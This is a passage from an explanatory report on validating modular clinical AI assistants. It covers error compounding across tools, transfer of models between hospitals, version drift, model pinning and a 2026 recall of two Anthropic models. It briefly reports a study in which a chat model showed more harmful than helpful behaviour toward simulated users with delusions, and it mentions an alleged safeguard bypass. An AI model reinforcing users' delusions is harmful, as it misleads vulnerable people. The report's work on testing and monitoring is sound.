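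When the steps tend to fail on the same cases, the chain succeeds more often on average, but the harm is concentrated in those cases. Suppose one case in ten is difficult, and the three steps succeed in 50%, 60% and 60% of difficult cases. To keep the same overall rates, they must succeed in about 92%, 99% and 99% of the easy ones. The chain then works in 82.5% of all cases, which is better than multiplying the overall rates would predict, but a hospital that looked only at this average would miss that it works in just 18% of the difficult ones.

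A bad input can also pass unnoticed. If the assistant sends last year's scan, the nodule tool measures it accurately, returns a plausible volume and reports no error. Cofala and colleagues found that when TxAgent retrieved the wrong tools, it often made errors in its later reasoning. In Zheng and colleagues' radiology simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of regular tasks but 32.7% of the hardest, which required long chains of steps. Its plans stayed fairly close to the correct ones, and most problems came from wrong intermediate results and mismatched inputs.

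Chains can also correct themselves, as the oncology agent did when a slide tool contradicted the patient's notes. Comparing the scan's date with the date in the doctor's request would catch the error with last year's scan. Multiplying the success rates therefore gives a useful warning, but only testing the whole chain, with difficult cases counted separately, can show its actual success rate.

### How aviation reuses tested software

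Aircraft makers have the same problem with software that they want to use on more than one aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had guidance on reusable software components since 2004, in Advisory Circular 20-148. A developer can have the evidence for a component accepted once, as part of an aircraft project, and later projects can use that evidence without repeating all the work behind it. The developer has to tell the next user what the component does, what it assumes, what its limits are and which faults remain unresolved. The company that installs it must then show that the assumptions hold on the new aircraft and complete the tests that depend on the new equipment.

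Older aircraft typically had a separate computer for each function, but many newer ones use modular avionics, in which several functions share the same hardware. DO-297, the industry's guidance for such systems, lets developers gain acceptance in steps, first for the hardware modules and the applications, then for the combined system, and finally for its installation in an aircraft. It treats changes and reuse as separate tasks. The approach depends on partitioning, which prevents one application from taking memory or processor time allocated to another. Engineers who update one application therefore have good grounds for not redoing most of the evidence for the others.

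The standard example of what happens when nobody rechecks an assumption is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in 1996. Its guidance system used unchanged software from Ariane 4, which had worked well on that rocket. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a number went outside the range the software's designers had assumed and became too large for the space allowed for it.

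A hospital can run each AI tool in its own partition, so that a fault in one can't corrupt another's memory. But the comparison with AI is limited because the tool descriptions usually share one prompt, where a new description can still change how the model uses an old tool. COTEX was an attempt to build something like a partition inside the weights, and the fall in detection shows that the separation was incomplete.

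### A statement of assumptions for an AI tool

An AI tool could come with a similar statement. Zheng and colleagues already gave each of their simulated tools a "tool card" that listed its category, capabilities, required and optional inputs, and performance. This is enough for an orchestrator to choose a tool, but too little for a hospital to decide whether old test results still apply. A fuller statement for a nodule tool might look like this:

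| Item | Example for a nodule tool |
|---|---|
| Accepted inputs | Chest CT scans that show both lungs; the scanner settings used in testing |
| Patients and purpose | People in lung cancer screening; finding and measuring nodules of 4 mm and above, not judging whether they are malignant |
| User of the result | A radiologist who is reading the same scan |
| Tested performance | The usual error in volume and diameter, by size and type of nodule, with the number of cases and sites |
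| Form of the result | Units, the date of the scan, and different replies for "no nodules found" and "measurement failed" |
| Behaviour outside the limits | Returns an error instead of a measurement |
| System used in testing | The orchestrator's version, the tool's description in the prompt, and the other tools in the list |
| Version and known faults | The exact version number, open problems, and the changes that require new tests |

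Software can check some of these items before every call, for example by rejecting a scan that shows only one lung or that belongs to a patient other than the one in the request. Anthropic notes that an input form can specify which fields are valid but not how to use them, such as which date format to write or when to fill in an optional field. In its internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. A supplier could therefore include worked examples in the statement, and a hospital could reuse them as tests.

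Other items need human judgement. No automatic check of the scan will reveal that the result is going to a language model instead of a radiologist. Suppliers are least able to fill in the item on the system used in testing, because every hospital has a different list of tools. A supplier could test its tool with a few common orchestrators and some deliberately similar tools, and report how often the model chose the right tool. The hospital would then have to repeat that part of the test with its own list whenever it added a tool, even if the nodule tool hadn't changed.

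## Whether a validated system works at another site

A second hospital that copies the assistant and its nodule tool will have different patients, scanners and databases. For the copy to work, the tool has to measure nodules as accurately there as it did at the first hospital. The orchestrator has to make equally good choices from notes written by different doctors, and the connections have to fetch the right scans and laboratory values. Any one of these can fail while the other two work.

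### What differs between hospitals

Many nodule tools have been tested on screening scans, which are thin-slice scans of fairly healthy people. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, Watanabe, Morisaka and colleagues (2026) tested two programs approved in Japan, one of them from Fujifilm, on ordinary 5 mm slices. The 102 patients all had confirmed or suspected lung cancer, like many patients at the hospital in the running example. The Fujifilm program found 89.2% of the 353 nodules and the other found 80.2%, while two radiologists found 90.4% and 94.3%. The programs also marked an average of 5.28 and 7.97 spots per scan that were not nodules, such as forks in blood vessels, compared with 1.61 and 3.56 for the radiologists. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark by looking at the scan, but an assistant that copied the Fujifilm program's marks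 into a case summary would add about five nonexistent nodules per patient.

A change of scanner can also make a model less accurate. Researchers usually measure the effect with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). *Impact of CT Intensity and Contrast Variability on Deep-Learning-Based Lung-Nodule Detection*, a review of 100 studies, reports that models trained on uniform scans frequently lost 10–20% of their AUC on outside scanners. The slide models in Ferber and colleagues' oncology agent learned from a single public collection, so they run a similar risk with another laboratory's stains.

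The orchestrator has to handle local habits of writing and treatment. A British doctor who writes "CT 3/12" wants a scan in three months, but an American might read it as a date. Truhn and Kather (2026), in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, warn that an unfamiliar note style or set of laboratory tests can change a system's recommendations without any visible error. Treatment advice can also be too closely tied to one institution. IBM's Watson system for cancer care reached hundreds of hospitals before it was discontinued in 2022. Hekler and Buettner list the main barriers as its reliance on invented training cases, its bias towards a single institution and its poor fit with local practice.

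Connections can fail because of a mismatch in units. Laboratories report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre, and a value of 1.0 in the first unit is about 88 in the second. If the assistant passes 88 to a dose calculator that uses milligrams per decilitre, the calculator will work out a healthy patient's dose as if their kidneys had almost stopped working.

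### How disease frequency changes a result

Even a tool that is equally accurate at both hospitals can give less trustworthy results at one of them. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know something else, the chance that the flag is right, which statisticians call the positive predictive value (PPV):

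PPV = (Se × *p*) / (Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*))

Here Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity and *p* is the share of patients who have the disease. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals would give these results:

| | Hospital where 10% have the disease | Hospital where 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 18 |
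| Patients without the disease | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 18 of 116 (about 16%) |

Doctors at the first hospital follow up one false alarm for every real case, and those at the second follow up more than five. If an orchestrator recommended a follow-up scan after every flag, half of those scans would follow false alarms at the first hospital and about 84% at the second, even though both hospitals use the same tool and orchestrator.

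*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one chest X-ray program at its factory setting in four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Visible nodules or masses were present in 4.0% of patients at one hospital and 18.8% at another, and the PPV for these findings ranged from 13% to 69% across the four. With the program's overall sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 89%, the formula predicts a range of only 23% to 62%, so frequency accounts for much of the spread but not all. Sensitivity also varied between hospitals, from 58% to 83%, and specificity from 83% to 94%. The numbers of nodules were small, with only eight positive cases at one hospital. Every patient had also needed a CT scan, so the rates would differ in routine use.

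### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of a medical AI model to transfer between sites involved a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that Epic itself put the model's AUC at 0.76 to 0.83.

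In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the group for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

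The move to a new hospital does not explain the whole gap. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Performance does differ between hospitals, however. Patel and colleagues tabulate a later study of nine hospitals in which the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Sepsis was most common, at about 12% of cases, in the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs. Frequency alone does not change an AUC, so something else about these hospitals must have made the task harder. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* suggests that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness in sicker patients.

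All of this concerns version 1. In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had first tuned the model to their own data.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
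|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites needed very different alert thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Local routine also limits the model's usefulness, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before they had a usable score, compared with 9.8% at Emory.

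Because all four sites tuned the model, the study can't show how well it would transfer without tuning. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Imaging tools at several sites

Most imaging models also lose some accuracy when they are used at a new site. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of externally tested deep-learning models, most of which did worse on outside data. Almost a quarter of the studies in that review reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found some loss in all six models it reviewed, often mainly in specificity, which means more false alarms. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain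 tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies tested their models on outside data.

Some of the best recent evidence on transfer between sites comes from breast screening. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five British screening services. It detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, counting cancers found up to 39 months later. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. The AI's advantage in detection held across all five services, although they used different equipment and procedures.

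The researchers then ran the AI at 12 sites in London without letting it affect care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women for more tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so it ranked women as well as before. The problem was the threshold, which the team had set on mammograms from 2016 and used on mammograms from 2023. After an adjustment, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, still above the human rate of 4.7% at both services.

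Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found that a new threshold was not enough in a Swiss screening programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, they ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from six sites with three makes of machine, and compared one threshold for all the images with a separate threshold for each machine.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
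| Cancers found with a shared threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers found with that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

Separate thresholds cut the share of women the AI flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% without lowering the number of cancers found. The AI remained weak on Philips images, though radiologists found 94.3% of the cancers on them. Only 35 women with cancer had a Philips mammogram, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested the thresholds on the same images, which makes the tuned results look a little better than a hospital should expect.

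### General models and agents

There is much less multi-site evidence for general models. Yi and colleagues cite a review of nine studies of language models that write radiology reports, and none of the studies included external validation. The clinicians' questions in the *Nature Medicine* comparison came from a single hospital group. A good score on a public exam shows that a model has medical knowledge, but not that it can interpret another hospital's notes.

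Tool-using agents have rarely been tested at more than one institution. Yi and colleagues describe a review that found 20 peer-reviewed studies of AI agents in clinical medicine, 65% of which used synthetic or curated data. None was a prospective trial at more than one centre. Another review found seven studies across healthcare, and only one of those agents had been used with real patients.

Lu and colleagues list how researchers validated 19 systems described as agents or as assisted by agents, mostly in pathology. They name an external cohort for only two. Renal-Agent, which grades kidney transplant biopsies, used 15,000 biopsies from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and 1,200 from an Australian collection. Pathology-o3 used slides from Stanford and one outside set of lymph nodes. Both are useful tests of whether a system can interpret another laboratory's slides, but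 stored slides do not test connections to a live record system. A third system, which matches cancer patients to clinical trials, was evaluated prospectively in 3,804 patients, so larger studies are feasible.

For most agents, a second hospital has evidence about individual tools at best, and almost none about whether the orchestrator will choose the right tool when the notes, tool list and patient mix all change at once.

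### Swapping tools or training broadly

If a tool fails at one site, advocates of modular systems would replace it there. The Swiss programme could keep its AI for the Siemens and GE machines and use another program, or radiologists alone, for the Philips images. Blum and colleagues suggest withdrawing AI from some machines. Correcting the same weakness in a single general model would mean retraining it, which could affect every other site and task. But to swap tools sensibly, a hospital has to know that the old one fails and the new one works, and Antonissen and colleagues found no published studies of some nodule products.

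The case for a general model is that broad training makes most swaps unnecessary, because a model trained on many scanners and styles of note will encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs. Every customer can also use the same weights, so a fault discovered at one hospital is a warning to the rest. Callaghan and colleagues' test with brain scans fits this view, since GPT-6 Astra handled a new way of displaying the images and the fine-tuned MedGemma did not.

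The Swiss results show that the number of training images is a poor predictor of whether a model will work at another site. According to an executive at the company that makes the program, it was trained on about 6 million images from more than 100 sites, but most came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This training did little to help it read Philips images. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier whether the training data included the hospital's own scanner models and enough patients like its own. This applies to both replacement tools and general models.

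None of these studies compares a locally chosen tool with a broadly trained model at the same hospitals. The British and Swiss results suggest that either would need a local check, and that a hospital should check the threshold first, because it is often wrong even when the model ranks patients well.

### What local tuning costs

Moving a threshold is the easiest kind of tuning because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it still takes data. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 cases from each of two British screening centres to choose that centre's threshold. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a product with six preset thresholds, which the supplier checks on local images before anyone uses the product. Retraining takes more data. Dutta, McMurry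 and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Mass General Brigham trained version 2 of the sepsis model on about 250,000 of its own encounters.

Tuning also makes results from one site less informative about another. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study all used "version 2", but each one's model had different weights. Emory's AUC of 0.90 shows what the method can achieve but is only weak evidence about Michigan's model. If all 95 organisations on version 2 tuned it, there would be 95 models, and each would need its own test.

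Such a test can be surprisingly large. The number of patients with the disease that a hospital needs in order to estimate sensitivity is roughly

*n* ≈ 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / *d*²

where *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of about 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 62. If 10% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to check about 620 people to find 62 cases. At 2% it needs 3,100, and in breast screening, where roughly eight women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening detects, it needs about 7,750. Even then it would know only that sensitivity probably lies between 70% and 90%. A small hospital could take years to collect enough cases of a rare disease.

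Hospitals can pool their cases more easily if they all use the same unmodified tool than if each has retrained it. A sensible compromise is to keep the weights the same everywhere and tune only the threshold, by type of machine where possible. The six Swiss sites would then need three thresholds instead of six. The data used for tuning have to be recent, as the London sites discovered, and somebody has to keep checking the threshold afterwards.

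Whether a system works at another site can also depend on how the disease is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested their retrained model on 198,494 encounters using three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Two hospitals therefore have to agree on a definition if they want to compare results.

### Data formats and tool protocols

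Shared standards remove much of the work of connecting a system to a new hospital. DICOM, the standard for medical images, stores each scan with labelled fields such as the patient, the scanner and the slice thickness. A nodule tool can therefore open scans from different manufacturers' machines and convert distances on the image into millimetres. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) does the same for patient records. A laboratory result, for example, has named fields for the patient, test, value and unit, so an assistant can request a creatinine result in the same way from any hospital that supports the standard.

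The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting a model to its tools. If both hospitals make their image archives available through servers that follow it, the second can connect its own archive without rebuilding the assistant. It can also replace the nodule tool without writing new software for every language model it might use.

Data can follow any of these standards and still differ in content. Two scanners can produce equally valid DICOM files that differ in noise and sharpness, and a model may score them differently, as the Swiss program did. FHIR has a field for the test code, but hospitals may fill it with local codes or leave some results in free text. Mass General Brigham had to match the sepsis model's inputs to its own equivalents, even though its record software and the model came from the same company. The Model Context Protocol specifies how to call a tool, but not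 what a nodule tool should measure. One tool might return the longest diameter and another the average of two diameters, both under the name "size".

Suppliers and record systems also limit what can pass between programs. The X-ray program that Basar and colleagues tested returns its findings to the archive as a picture or PDF. That suits a radiologist, but an orchestrator would have to extract the results from the file. At the time of the London study, the national breast screening software could not automatically accept the AI's results. It also required a reason for every recall, which the AI did not supply.

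Some of these problems are easy to catch. Truhn and Kather recommend that the software around each tool check the form of every input and reject values outside a plausible range, which would stop a creatinine of 88 from reaching a calculator that expects milligrams. They also recommend a silent trial, in which the system works on real cases but doctors never see its answers. The hospital then compares those answers with signed reports or the minutes of case meetings. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model silently for almost six months before considering whether to use it. For an assistant with tools, a silent trial also tests the nodule measurements, the orchestrator's choices and the local connections together, on the hospital's own patients. The hospital should record each tool call as well as the final answer, so it can tell which of the three went wrong.

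## Components that change after validation: version drift

A silent trial tests only the configuration running at the time, and later changes can make its results out of date. In data drift, the patients, users or inputs change while the software stays the same. This happened at the London breast screening sites, where an AI with a threshold set on mammograms from 2016 recalled too many women in 2023. In version drift, the software changes, whether or not the patients do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also describes concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes, as it would if a new guideline recommended an earlier follow-up scan for the same nodule.

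A hospital can often tell version drift from data drift by storing a set of old cases and rerunning them. If the answers have clearly changed, the software has probably changed. If the answers are the same but performance on current patients has fallen, a change in the patients or scanners is the more likely cause. Stored cases usually bypass the live connections to the image archive and patient record, so those connections need a separate check.

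### What can change without retraining

In the nodule assistant, at least six things can change without the hospital retraining anything:

| Component | Who can change it | A possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs it | New weights or new serving software give different answers under the same name |
| Tool's code | The tool's supplier | The tool measures the same nodule as slightly larger |
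| Tool's description | The supplier or the hospital | The model starts to send the tool scans it can't handle |
| Prompt and settings | The hospital or the assistant's supplier | Shorter summaries leave out the margin of error |
| Document store | The hospital | The assistant finds an old guideline alongside its replacement |
| Web source | The website's owner | A page moves, or its advice changes |

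Small changes to the software around a model can noticeably affect its work. In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three such changes. One, on 4 March, lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering; Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after complaints. Another, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept losing its record of why it had made earlier tool calls. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

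The third change was a line in the prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after releasing it. A hospital could add a similar line to get shorter case summaries, and it would probably do less testing first.

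Changes to a tool's description or input form may matter less than additions to the list of tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) altered the text a small model was given about its tools without changing what the tools did. On 300 tasks, adding outdated examples to the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renaming input fields lowered it by 0.7. These drops amount to about four tasks and two tasks, so chance could explain them. Adding one tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points. With all three changes combined, the model failed on 22 tasks it had previously got right, and an automatic check of each request's form caught 20 of these failures.

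That check would not help if a tool's output kept its form but changed its meaning, for example by switching from millimetres to centimetres. The model may not notice the change either. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan, who introduced faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

The number of possible configurations is the product of the number of versions of each component. Five components with three versions each give

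3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

and a sixth component with three versions would raise the total to 729. One hospital will use only a few of these. If it starts with the oldest version of all five components and installs the ten updates one at a time, it passes through 11 configurations. But another hospital may install the same updates in a different order, and a supplier that tests its tool with one combination may have no customer running exactly that combination.

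### Changes in hosted models

The best-known study of changes in hosted models is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked the models to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 mostly did not follow the step-by-step instruction. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four, and it classified 98.7% of the numbers as not prime. In March, the instruction had raised GPT-4's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made almost no difference.

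The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Both usually skipped the divisions needed to check. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the paper had not shown any loss of capability.

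Chen and colleagues' revised test had 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March version still did much better. Their result probably differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of all composites in that range are even, so a model can classify those from the last digit. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

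The dispute matters less to a hospital than to a researcher. If an assistant stops reporting the margin of error, doctors have the same problem whether the model has lost the ability or needs a new prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise warn that a change in behaviour can break a product built on a model.

OpenAI had offered the March and June models as separate versions, so the study did not show that a model had changed under a fixed name. Later studies looked for such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first words, or parts of words, of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared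 averages over 24 requests and flagged only shifts far outside the endpoint's usual variation.

They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked some of the companies about the changes, two declined to share details. One of them, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

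Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many model hosts, returned these probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needed only the models' ordinary output. They looked for prompts to which a model was almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which word it favours. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. The host's public changelog confirmed that one of them had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

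Both methods can also detect changes in hardware or numerical rounding, and neither shows whether the answers became worse. The OpenAI results are encouraging because they suggest that a large company can keep a hosted model stable for months. The open-weight results are less worrying than they seem, since a hospital can download those models and run them itself.

Some model names are designed to point to newer versions over time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 using 14 conversations with a simulated user, many of them about delusions or conspiracy theories, and compared the results with another project's from August. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and in October the balance was reversed. The change was an improvement, but a hospital that had validated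 the model in August would have been using a quite different one under the same name by October.

### Pinning and retirement

Pinning fixes a component to a named version so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. For a hosted model, the hospital requests a specific version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, instead of a name that the supplier can move to a newer model. The hospital also has to pin its tools, prompts and documents, because the system can still change if only the model is fixed.

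A pinned model works only as long as its supplier runs it. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, and in *Model deprecations* it promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and shut it off on 30 November, 14 months after the date in its name. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, gives only 14 days' notice.

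Sixty days' notice is short for a hospital. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model silently for almost six months, so a hospital that wanted a trial of that length would have to start testing the next model well before the notice arrived. Anthropic publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which makes this easier. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

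A customer who pins a hosted model can still get bad answers if the supplier changes the machines and software that run it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Chauvin and colleagues report that the faults went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

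A hospital that downloads a model can keep the weights for as long as it likes, but it will eventually have to change the hardware and software around them. Its graphics processors will fail, and its operating system will need security updates. New processors or software can slightly change a model's output even when the weights are identical. The patient record system will change too, and a ten-year-old model may not be able to use the new connections. Pinning lets the hospital choose when to make such changes.

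### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A component can also disappear without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it shut the models off for everyone (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

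According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the company's objection to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness. In June, Lawfare called the recall the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A technology industry source told Axios that customers abroad would now find it harder to commit to American models (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

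Few hospitals, if any, could have validated such new models, so the episode is a warning about continuity of service, not evidence of harm to patients. Pinning would not have helped. A hospital using Fable 5 as its orchestrator would have lost the assistant for 19 days, although radiologists could still have opened the nodule tool directly. If the hospital had used Fable 5 as a single general model, it would have lost the measurements too. The best protection for both setups was a second, already tested configuration that used an older model or one from another supplier, since the order named only the two newest models.

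### Rerunning a fixed set of cases

The basic check for version drift is a fixed test set, which the hospital reruns on a schedule and before it accepts any update. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much a system has changed between one version and the next:

*D* = Pr[*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*)]

Here *g*(*x*) is the type of outcome for case *x*, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If 30 of 500 stored cases used to produce a measurement and now produce a referral, *D* is 6%, and someone should look at those 30 cases, though the change may be an improvement. *D* does not change when a wrong volume replaces a right one, because both are answers, so the hospital has to score correctness separately.

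An overall score can hide a serious fault in one task. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, therefore recommend writing requirements for each kind of risk and blocking any update that fails one. For the nodule assistant, the hospital might require the right patient and the right units in every test case, but accept clumsy wording in a few. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts, Chishti and colleagues found that results on some kinds of task stayed stable between versions of Claude, while results on tasks with a strict output format changed considerably. They chose their thresholds by intuition and ran each prompt only three to five times, so the trial is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how often models change.

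Many test sets are too small to detect a change that matters. Suppose the assistant got 90% of cases right at validation and the hospital wants to know whether that has fallen to 85%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With a separate random sample for each version, the number of cases needed per version is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

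where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. This gives

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

With 100 cases per version, the hospital would have less than a 20% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 87%, would take about 1,800 cases per version.

Rerunning the same cases on both versions can take fewer, because most of them come out the same way and only the changed ones carry information. If *c* is the share of cases that change in either direction and *d* is the fall in accuracy, then

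*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*c* − *d*²) / *d*²

For the same fall from 90% to 85%, the number of cases depends on how many change:

| Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1% | 210 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 310 |
| 10% | 5% | 460 |
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 680 |

Even when the two versions' mistakes are unrelated (last row), the hospital needs 680 labelled cases if it tests both versions on the same cases, compared with 1,360 for two separate samples. The first column shows the rate of negative flips. The hospital should inspect each of these flips, whatever the overall result.

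The paired test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, for example, was too small. They added a step that repaired faulty tool requests, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 200 cases rose from 84.0% to 86.0%. Four cases improved and none got worse. If the step had no real effect, four changed cases would still all go the same way one time in eight, so the result was not statistically significant. Six cases all going the same way would have been significant.

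Some answers change between runs of the same software. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that in Chen and colleagues' study, answers from the same GPT version differed from each other 2.8% of the time in one comparison and 7.0% in another. A hospital should therefore run its current version twice to measure this background variation before testing a new one. It should also expect false alarms, since a weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three a year even if nothing had changed.

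### Reviewing real outputs and setting alarms

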